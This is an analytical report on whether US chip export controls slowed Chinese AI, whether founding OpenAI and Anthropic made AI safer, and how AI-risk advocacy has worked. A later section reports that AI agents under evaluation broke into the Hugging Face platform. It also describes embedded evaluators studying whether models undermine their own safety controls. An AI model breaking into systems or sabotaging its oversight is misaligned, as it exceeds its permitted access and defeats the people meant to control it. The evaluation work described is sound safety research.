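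More recently, Chinese companies have shown signs of delay. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. His admission deserves some weight because executives have reason to reassure investors, though they may also like to blame foreign rules for their own failures. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, was behind schedule. A person familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

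The rule on renting took effect only on 19 November, and some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. It can hardly be the main reason a model due in November was already late by the 26th, although some providers may have cut off Chinese customers early. Oracle, for example, cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November.

American companies were also cracking down on distillation at the time. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, suggests separating the two causes by looking at which models are late. Developers use distillation to refine models they have already built, so losing access to it should mostly delay smaller updates. Losing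 rented chips should mostly delay new flagship models, which need the largest training runs. If only small updates are late, the chip rule is probably not responsible.

### Did the controls make China more self-reliant?

Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build the industry they were meant to hold back. Whether they are right depends on whether the controls made China more self-reliant than it would have become anyway, since it was trying to build that industry long before October 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan aimed for domestic companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025. A national investment fund put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and began a second phase of about $28 billion in 2019. As Bonnet and colleagues note, China's share of world chip production rose sharply in 2023, plausibly because factories planned years earlier were opening.

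Market shares are a poor measure of whether export controls have slowed Chinese AI. Huawei's share of AI processor sales in China roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But a company's share can rise just because imports fall. If a domestic company sells 20 chips and foreign companies sell 80, its share is 20%. If the controls halve foreign sales to 40, its share rises to 33% even though it sells no more chips.

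The controls also make it harder for China to produce its own chips by restricting its access to chipmaking equipment. SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's processors, still cannot produce the most advanced chips, partly because it struggles to get the best tools. CXMT has begun making a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

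The controls may have affected software too. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted "forks" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy that a programmer makes to use or change a project. Around the time of four American policy announcements, weekly forks of projects related to language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) rose by 0.143 per project among users they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. They describe this as "consistent with" a shift towards open AI, which anyone can run and adapt. They say American policy is associated with the shift but do not claim that it caused it.

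That caution is justified. One of the four events was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. Another was the tightening of controls on 2 December 2024. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, which could by itself explain a jump in Chinese interest. The researchers also inferred users' locations from the time of day, assigning 18 hours to China and the other six to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records usually are, the "Chinese" group includes people forking projects during the European working day and the American morning.

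Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on making AI run with less computing power increased relative to American research. This fits the idea that scarcity changed what researchers worked on. But they counted papers instead of measuring each topic's share of all AI papers, so general growth in Chinese AI research would have produced some of the increase.

The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared Chinese companies on the list with similar ones not on it, from 2012 to 2024. They estimate that being put on the list reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but did not significantly change a measure of whether companies could pay their debts. They conclude that being on the list shrinks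 companies but, on average, does not put them out of business.

The government picks large firms in strategic industries, often for reasons that do not appear in their accounts, such as links to the military. The true losses are larger than the estimates if it tends to pick firms that were about to grow, and smaller if customers and banks were already avoiding those firms.

The sample is also selective, because only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies had enough financial data, including at least three years of accounts from after the listing. This requirement excluded any company that closed within three years of being listed, so the study is weak evidence that listed companies survive. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed companies had moved business to new sister companies, which would make the listed companies' losses look larger than they were.

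Several studies found that listed companies innovate more, with more patents and higher research spending relative to revenue. But that ratio can rise without any extra research. If a company with revenue of 100 spends 10 on research, and its revenue falls by 58% while its research spending stays the same, the ratio rises from 10% to 24%. Another study avoids this problem by measuring research spending itself, which rose by about 50% among Chinese firms exposed to a 2007 American rule on exports with military uses. So controls can probably spur research, but a company may spend more on research and still end up with worse chips than it could have bought without the controls.

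Beijing turned away H200 chips when it could have had them, which suggests that lifting the controls would not end its push for self-reliance. It may have always wanted a domestic industry, or it may have learned from earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers. If it learned this from the controls, the United States cannot undo that effect by granting licences.

### The Cold War precedent

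The United States has tried to keep technology from a rival superpower before. From 1949 to 1994, it worked with most of its NATO allies and Japan in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to stop advanced technology with military uses from reaching the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union stayed behind in electronics throughout but remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, so supporters could say that CoCom worked and critics could say that it failed.

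Even with the whole history available, scholars cannot say how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Philip Hanson, who wrote an authoritative study and concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and that Soviet spying and purchases had cut it to four to six years by the mid-1980s. The figures for the 1970s are far apart, and both came from people with an interest in the controls, who might want to show that the programme had gained something or to argue for stricter enforcement by showing how much had leaked.

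The main rival explanation for the Soviet lag is that the Soviet economy was bad at using new technology. Soviet agents and buyers obtained a great deal of Western equipment, but factories struggled to copy it or spread it to other industries. Managers of one chemical plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands and turn three times anticlockwise. If the Soviet Union would have lagged badly even without CoCom, its lag is weak evidence that such controls work.

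*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the same approach will work less well against China, whose companies quickly absorb foreign technology and improve on it. Leaks therefore do more damage, because a smuggled machine is worth more to a country that can learn from it. For the same reason, China also loses more from each chip or machine that the controls stop.

CoCom is more useful as evidence about how controls change over time. Officials kept adding to the list of restricted goods. Members asked for exceptions, which reached thousands a year in the 1970s, and some ignored the rules. Japan's Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company sold the Soviets milling machines that helped them build quieter submarines. Toshiba Machine had refused until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The American chip controls have already expanded several times, and the surge in European and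 Japanese equipment sales resembles the rivalry between CoCom's members. CoCom's history is a reason not to assume that the chip controls' effect in 2026 will last, although one case cannot show that they will weaken in the same way.

### Why some people say "working" and others "failed"

People who disagree about the chip controls often judge them against different goals and baselines.

| Verdict | Goal | Baseline | Evidence usually given |
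|---|---|---|---|
| The controls are working | Keep China's computing power well below America's | Chinese companies can buy any chip they want | Chinese companies rent and smuggle chips and warn of shortages |
| The controls have failed | Keep China from building models close to the best | A complete ban without leaks | Chinese models are about six months behind |
| The controls have backfired | Keep China dependent on American chips | Nvidia continues to sell freely | Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share |

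The first two verdicts can both be true, because China can have much less computing power than it would have had with free trade and still build models close to the best. The third contradicts the first only if the controls have added more to China's own chip production than they have cut from its supply of foreign chips. The shortages of late 2026 suggest that this had not happened by then, but it could by 2030, as in Rhodium's scenario where Chinese production grows quickly. Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the best-known advocate of the third view. His company profits from selling to China, which is a reason to check his evidence but doesn't make him wrong.

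The official goal has also changed. The Biden administration said it was protecting a "small yard" of technologies with military uses. Bonnet and colleagues describe a shift from national security towards winning a technological race. In 2025 the Trump administration used Nvidia's H20 chip as leverage in a dispute over minerals. Letting Nvidia sell the H20 again gave Chinese developers more computing power, but it may have succeeded as a trade deal.

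Early judgments of export controls have proved wrong before. When the first Trump administration cut off Huawei, commentators called it a "lethal blow", but the company recovered, developed its own operating system and became a major maker of AI processors. A judgment of the AI chip controls made in late 2026 will probably change too, as Chinese factories improve and as it becomes clear whether officials are enforcing the new rule.

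A full account would also include losses outside China. A study cited by Bonnet and colleagues found that American suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs after the US government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. Nobody has measured these losses on the same scale as a delay in Chinese AI, so there is no estimate of the controls' net effect.

### Does a slower China make AI safer?

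Whether slowing Chinese AI improves outcomes depends partly on which danger worries a person most. Someone who mainly fears what the Chinese military could do with AI may count any delay as an improvement. If the main fear is that developers will lose control of powerful AI, judging the delay requires knowing whether it leads anyone to build that AI more carefully.

The main argument that slowing Chinese AI would improve outcomes concerns AI systems that design their own successors without human help. Anthropic and others expect such systems to be powerful and dangerous enough to justify limiting the speed of development, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. As Rhodium Group explains the argument, the United States can slow down only if China does too. Tighter chip controls would therefore give American developers time to test their systems and make them safe.

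For export controls to improve outcomes this way, American companies have to use the extra time to slow down. A larger lead over China removes one reason for them to hurry, but they would still be competing with one another, and they or their government might try to extend the lead instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that controls add six months to the American lead, and that there is a 20% chance the United States uses all six months to slow down and an 80% chance it uses none. The expected slowdown is 1.2 months.

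How much a delay improves safety also depends on when it happens. Even a few months could be very valuable in the critical year, but a delay that ends before anyone builds the dangerous systems would do little. American controls may have less effect from 2028 if domestic chips supply nearly 90% of the Chinese market by then, as UBS expects.

Controls may also make the rivalry worse. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from fully committing to strict enforcement. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Chinese laboratories will try harder to steal American models, and a successful theft could erase a years-long lead in a day. Developers short of computing power might also cut back on safety tests to free up chips for training. On the other hand, the restrictions give the United States something to offer in negotiations. It traded access to chips for minerals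 in 2025 and could in principle trade access for limits on dangerous AI.

If American controls pushed Chinese companies towards releasing open models, they may have spread powerful AI more widely while slowing its development. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone can download and modify them. Outside researchers can then study the models, but people can also remove safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw a model once it is published.

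The evidence that the controls pushed Chinese companies to publish their models is weak. Chinese government policy encouraged open collaboration as early as 2015, and companies have commercial reasons to attract developers to their models. If the companies would have published anyway, the controls may have reduced the danger, because companies with fewer chips would have had weaker models to publish. If the controls led them to publish, the danger may have grown even though each model was weaker as a result.

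Researchers can check one part of the safety argument without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If a larger lead gives the United States room to be careful, we would expect American developers to test their systems for longer as the lead grows, or the government to accept limits it rejected when China was closer. Finding such a change would not prove that the controls caused it. But if the November 2026 rule widens the lead and American companies do not slow down, it will be hard to argue that holding China back makes them more careful.

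## Did founding safety-focused AI laboratories improve AI outcomes?

People worried about the dangers of AI founded two of the leading American developers, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, partly so that someone careful would be building the most advanced systems. There is good evidence that OpenAI led Google to release chatbots sooner. Anthropic probably helped spread a type of safety policy to its rivals, though others also played a large part. Nobody has shown whether either laboratory made an AI catastrophe more or less likely.

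Most of the evidence about the founders' intentions comes from the companies, their funders or their opponents in court. Each benefits from a particular version of events, so their statements need the same caution as President Lagos's claim to have cornered the Chilean right.

### What OpenAI's founders expected

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the files of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman was in effect estimating a counterfactual, in which Google would build AI first if nobody founded a new laboratory.

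*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the messages that followed. In June, Altman proposed a non-profit that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement". In November, he planned bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, who became chief technology officer, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group that would collaborate widely.

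OpenAI (2015) said in its public launch statement that a non-profit, free from the need to make money, could concentrate on benefiting everyone. It promised that its researchers would publish their work and that AI would be spread as widely "as possible". In the copy that Conn (2015) published on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, that last phrase is "as is possible safely". This small difference is a reason to look for copies made at the time.

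Musk wrote that the whole point of the statement was to attract talented people, so the private emails are better evidence of what the founders believed. However, OpenAI and the parties to a lawsuit had their own reasons for making the emails public.

In January 2016 someone also warned Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that giving AI away could make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building powerful AI, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime. On an early mission page, OpenAI likewise said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

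OpenAI's founders expected from the start to compete with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI promptly raised their salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later, Musk told Brockman that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control it. Sutskever and Brockman described its goal as making the future good and avoiding a dictatorship built on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They feared that Musk's terms would let him become the dictator. They also admitted that the hope of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions, and the admission is more believable because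 it was awkward for them. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI's launch statement had described freedom from financial pressure as the organisation's main advantage.

### A $30 million bet on influence

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, not the money. It hoped to increase safety research inside and outside OpenAI and to help shape discussions of AI policy. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extremely important if someone developed transformative AI within 20 years.

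The explanation is unusually useful to an evaluator because it lists questions to ask later: whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did in concrete ways, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups, and whether the two organisations still agreed about the main risks. However, it does not specify which answers would count as failure, or what OpenAI would have done without the grant. It also discloses that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

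Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important. OpenAI's importance made influence over it more valuable, but doesn't show that Karnofsky had any. A bad result also wouldn't prove that the grant was a mistake, because Open Philanthropy said it was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

The board's power later proved limited. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, so the episode is better evidence about the board as a safeguard than about what he achieved on it.

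### What Anthropic's founders expected

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced Anthropic's founding to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after that deal. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least nine others had left OpenAI. Anthropic's launch announcement (2021) said the research company would use its first $124 million to develop large AI systems that people could steer and understand.

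Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a fuller account, though it appeared two years after the decision. It argues that some dangers appear only in the most capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so careful researchers need to build such models. It also acknowledges the risk that "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". To limit this risk, Anthropic generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable. It also used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it.

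Amodei later described a wider aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that a careful company could start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices, making AI less dangerous than if Anthropic did not exist. The essay is a chief executive's account of his own reasons, written five years later and after commercial success, so it is weaker evidence of what he expected in 2021 than a document from that year would be.

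The founders' early statements about staying behind the frontier are disputed. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. *Core views* makes a weaker commitment, saying that Anthropic must avoid speeding up dangerous technology but that safety researchers need to work on systems that are not far behind the best.

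### Which world to compare with

"Without OpenAI" and "without Anthropic" can each mean several things.

| Baseline | For OpenAI | For Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No such laboratory | Google and DeepMind keep their lead, with no non-profit challenger | OpenAI has one fewer serious rival |
| The same people stay where they were | Google, DeepMind and Facebook employ several of the founding researchers | At least 11 people, including leaders of important research, stay at OpenAI |
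| Others found a rival | Another company challenges Google, perhaps with less interest in safety | Another group starts a company, perhaps without a safety purpose |

The emails help estimate the second baseline for OpenAI. Brockman noted in 2016 that DeepMind had offered one founding member $250,000 a year and that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Without OpenAI, these people would probably have strengthened the companies that Altman wanted to beat. Some of the advances they made at OpenAI would then have happened elsewhere, so OpenAI's founding sped up AI less than its achievements suggest.

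If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the company would have kept some of its most safety-minded researchers and perhaps listened to them. It would also have kept the people who had done most to make its models powerful. Which effect matters more depends on how much influence the founders still had by 2020, and the people best placed to judge that were on opposing sides of the dispute.

The two foundings also have to be judged separately. Anthropic in its present form would not exist without OpenAI, so its benefits and harms count among the side effects of founding OpenAI. Anthropic's founding has to be compared with a world where OpenAI already existed. Anthropic's founders may therefore have improved matters even if the world would have been safer with neither company.

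### Claims and tests

Supporters and critics make six main claims. The table gives each a hoop test, which a true claim should pass, and a smoking-gun test, which a false claim would rarely pass.

| Claim | Who makes it | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories advanced safety research | Anthropic | Other developers use methods that began there | A rival's records show that it had rejected the work until a laboratory published it |
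| Rivals copy their safety policies | Amodei | Rivals' policies come later and share specific features | A rival's private document gives the laboratory's policy as its reason |
| They give governments better advice | Open Philanthropy, Amodei | Laws or agreements contain their proposals | An official writes privately that they changed her mind |
| They brought powerful AI forward | Critics of both laboratories | They built or released something before rivals did | A rival's plans show that it meant to wait |
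| They made the race fiercer | Mowshowitz | Rivals hurry after their releases | A rival's memo orders shorter safety tests because of a release |
| They drew talent and money away from safety work | Hoffman | People or funders chose them over safety groups | A funder's files show that it dropped a planned grant to a safety group |

The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, makes the fifth claim most directly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that Anthropic pulls other companies towards better practices, but argues that it also pulls them into a race to build superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His concession is stronger evidence than his claim that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, because it weakens his own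 case.

Soon after Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, Hoffman objected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was diverting attention and resources from groups working directly on the safety of superintelligence. The grant was certainly larger than what those groups had received. But Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often reluctant to supply too much of any one organisation's budget, which suggests that it would not have given a small safety group $30 million instead.

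The claim about research is harder to judge because the same work can be both a benefit and a harm. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Later versions made language models less likely to give harmful answers, but also made them pleasant enough to sell. *Core views* mentions a debate over whether such work was "really" safety research and says that it was. Anyone who credits OpenAI's founding with the method should also count the method's contribution to the chatbots that followed. DeepMind's part in the paper suggests that something similar might have appeared without OpenAI.

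### From GPT-3 to Google's "code red"

The chain of events from OpenAI to Google's response begins with people who later founded Anthropic. In 2019 they worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves when its developers make it larger and train it on more data. According to *Core views*, they then led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Anthropic has an interest in advertising its founders' skill, but their names are on the published papers.

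GPT-3 may have led Google to build larger models sooner. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, and in 2022 it described PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3. This timing is only weak evidence of GPT-3's influence, because it also fits the rival explanation that the same advances were coming anyway. Google's own researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and Google had published a paper on a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, months before GPT-3.

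The evidence about ChatGPT is stronger. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported two weeks later that Google's leaders had told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because mistakes would damage its reputation. Before the end of December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

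Google therefore had the technology, gave its staff a reason for holding it back, and reversed course within weeks. If it had been about to release a chatbot anyway, both the explanation and the alarm would be surprising. This is close to smoking-gun evidence that ChatGPT brought Google's release forward. However, Google had begun letting small groups of users try LaMDA in August 2022, so a wider release was probably coming eventually.

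How much sooner Google acted because of ChatGPT depends on when another product might have prompted the same response. Meta put a language model for scientists online in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days of criticism. Character.AI, founded by two former Google researchers, already offered chatbots to the public, and Anthropic had Claude. If, without ChatGPT, there was a 10% chance each month that some other product would have prompted the response, the average wait would have been ten months. At 5% a month, it would have been 20 months. It is fairly clear that ChatGPT made Google act sooner, but nobody knows the true monthly chance, so any estimate of how much sooner is a matter of judgement.

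Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back seems to have gained very little time, because OpenAI released ChatGPT within the year. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had been spreading inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, before it rushed out ChatGPT. If the rumours influenced OpenAI's decision, the existence of a second laboratory hastened the release even though Anthropic had held Claude back. This is one magazine's account of what insiders said, and OpenAI had other reasons to launch.

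An earlier chatbot release does not necessarily mean earlier dangerous AI. ChatGPT probably sped up the development of stronger models by attracting users, investors and rivals, but any successful chatbot would have attracted some of that money. The release also alerted the public and governments. OpenAI has long defended gradual release by arguing that society needs time to adapt, and the government summits on AI safety in 2023 and 2024 probably would not have happened so soon without ChatGPT.

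### How a safety policy spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to test its models for these abilities, and to stop training more powerful ones if it did not yet have the safeguards a level required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published policies with the same basic structure.

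| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic announces plans for commitments tied to capability thresholds |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety promises to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy, and a week later the evaluators now called METR publish a general guide to such policies |
| October 2023 | Companies describe their safety policies at the British government's request, just before its AI summit |
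| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promise to have such policies |

The claim that other labs copied Anthropic passes its hoop test, because their policies came later and also base safeguards on models' measured abilities. But three rival explanations pass the same test.

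Other AI companies may have adopted safety policies like Anthropic's because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised all of them. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, it credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework that inspired the policy. Companies rarely give away credit they could keep, so this is good evidence that the idea did not begin with Anthropic alone. But METR still needed a company to adopt such a policy first, and one whose founders already shared its worries was the most likely to agree. Both METR's advice and Anthropic's example may have been necessary for the policies to spread.

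Government pressure explains the timing better. OpenAI first announced that it was working on such a policy the week before the British summit, and Google DeepMind published its policy the week before the Seoul summit. Suppose OpenAI had an 80% chance of publishing within four months of Anthropic if it was following Anthropic's example, and a 60% chance if it was only responding to governments. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, so publishing that soon is only weak evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

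The British government's list of recommended practices, published at the time of the summit, included "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembles the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If officials took the idea from Anthropic and then pressed other companies to adopt it, government pressure was one of the ways Anthropic influenced those companies. An evaluator who treated that pressure only as a rival explanation would give Anthropic too little credit.

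The companies may also have developed the idea in parallel. Researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR's parent organisation were already exchanging ideas before there was a policy to copy. In May 2023 they jointly published a paper on testing models for extreme risks.

Amodei describes a different mechanism. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders could check this against a rival's recruitment records. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may mention a practice because they expect Anthropic to like it, which would give rivals a false idea of what candidates care about.

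Anthropic probably made these policies appear sooner and look more alike than they otherwise would have. It's much less certain that, without Anthropic, there would have been none by 2025. A published policy is only a surrogate outcome, so its existence doesn't show that it made anyone safer.

### When the pledge to pause became costly

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would not hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies partly on a roadmap of public goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend) and policy.

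*Core views* described Anthropic's plan to commit to developing models beyond a certain threshold only if it could meet safety standards. A company that binds itself regardless of its rivals would have kept that commitment, so after the revision, the claim that Anthropic is such a company fails a hoop test. The revision does less damage to the claim that Anthropic's policy improved practices elsewhere, since the testing and reporting could continue without the commitment.

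Rivals may also copy the revision, since if they copy a respected laboratory's strict policies, they can copy its looser ones too. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a pause by one company would achieve little if the others carried on, which may be true but was equally foreseeable in 2023.

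### The call to slow down

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had caused similar, less severe incidents. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the first of these and the growing use of AI to build its successors as his reasons for wanting to slow the improvement of AI models. He proposed three steps:

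- Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like access".
- Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress.
- Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei's proposal also comes from someone with a stake in the outcome. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a general slowdown can benefit a company already near the front of the field.

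Altman replied that he agreed "with Dario" about pacing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too. Because Altman named a competitor while promising to match its policy, his reply is far stronger evidence of copying than anything in the public record of 2023. However, Altman said that pacing had already been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and two METR employees and another researcher had already investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's premises.

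The result fell short of what either promise suggested. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the team had six people. The team could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

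METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much those redactions can cover. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is consistent both with its stated worry about acceleration and with protecting trade secrets. METR negotiated the right to say what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

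In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators, each with a different task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo's team spoke to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that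 evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that leading AI companies signed in late September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, which the announcement did not mention. Anthropic's example probably explains most of the pledge, while the accord and public anger over the incidents may explain much of what OpenAI did.

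In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. His first step produced visible changes at two companies within three months. The other two steps, which would directly slow companies down, have produced much less.

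### Could anyone calculate the balance?

No estimate of either laboratory's net effect is widely accepted, and Amodei gives no figure when he claims that Anthropic can lower the overall risk. An estimate would need to include how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of the laboratory, how much each lost month matters, and how much the laboratory's research and example reduce the danger. There is some evidence of ChatGPT's effect on timing, and safety policies did spread, but the rest of the calculation is a matter of judgement.

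The value of a lost month is particularly hard to agree on. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On that view, releasing ChatGPT early wasted little research time in 2023. But an early start may also bring every later stage forward, leaving governments and outside researchers less time to prepare before AI reaches those critical levels.

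Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic and its founders. Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by six months, and each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points, raising the risk to 10.6%. Its research and influence then cut that risk by a tenth, to about 9.5%, so its founding makes the world slightly safer. If each lost month adds 0.3 points instead, the risk rises to 11.8% and the same cut lowers it only to about 10.6%, so its founding makes the world more dangerous.

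Choosing a different baseline can also reverse the answer. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI and cut the risk by a fifteenth without speeding up AI development, the risk would have been 9.3%. Even if each month of acceleration added less risk, as assumed above, leaving to found Anthropic would have been worse than staying, although it would still have lowered the risk compared with a world in which the founders had never worked on AI.

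## Has public advocacy about AI risk changed law and company conduct?

People worried about AI have tried to influence governments and companies through open letters, protests, lobbying and campaigns for particular laws. Their warnings probably helped turn the British government's attention to catastrophic risks in 2023. In California, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 very likely led to a weaker law a year later. Members of Congress proposed several AI safety bills in 2026, but an attack by AI agents that summer explains those bills at least as well as the campaigning does. This evidence doesn't show whether an AI catastrophe has become less likely.

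### Why campaigns are hard to evaluate

Teles and Schmitt (2011) argue in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* that a campaign can't count its results the way a food bank counts the people it feeds each day, because little may seem to happen for decades before a law suddenly passes. Work done in those decades can still matter, since campaigners who have kept going are ready when the political mood changes. But an evaluator can't easily tell during that time whether a campaign will ever get its chance.

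Opponents also learn to counter tactics that work. Public-interest groups had great success with lawsuits in the 1970s, until their targets organised and found ways to push back. Tactics can also wear out through overuse. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show public support, but it became nearly useless when everyone started doing it. A tactic may therefore achieve less next time than its past record suggests. Many groups also work on the same law at once, and each has a reason to overstate its own part.

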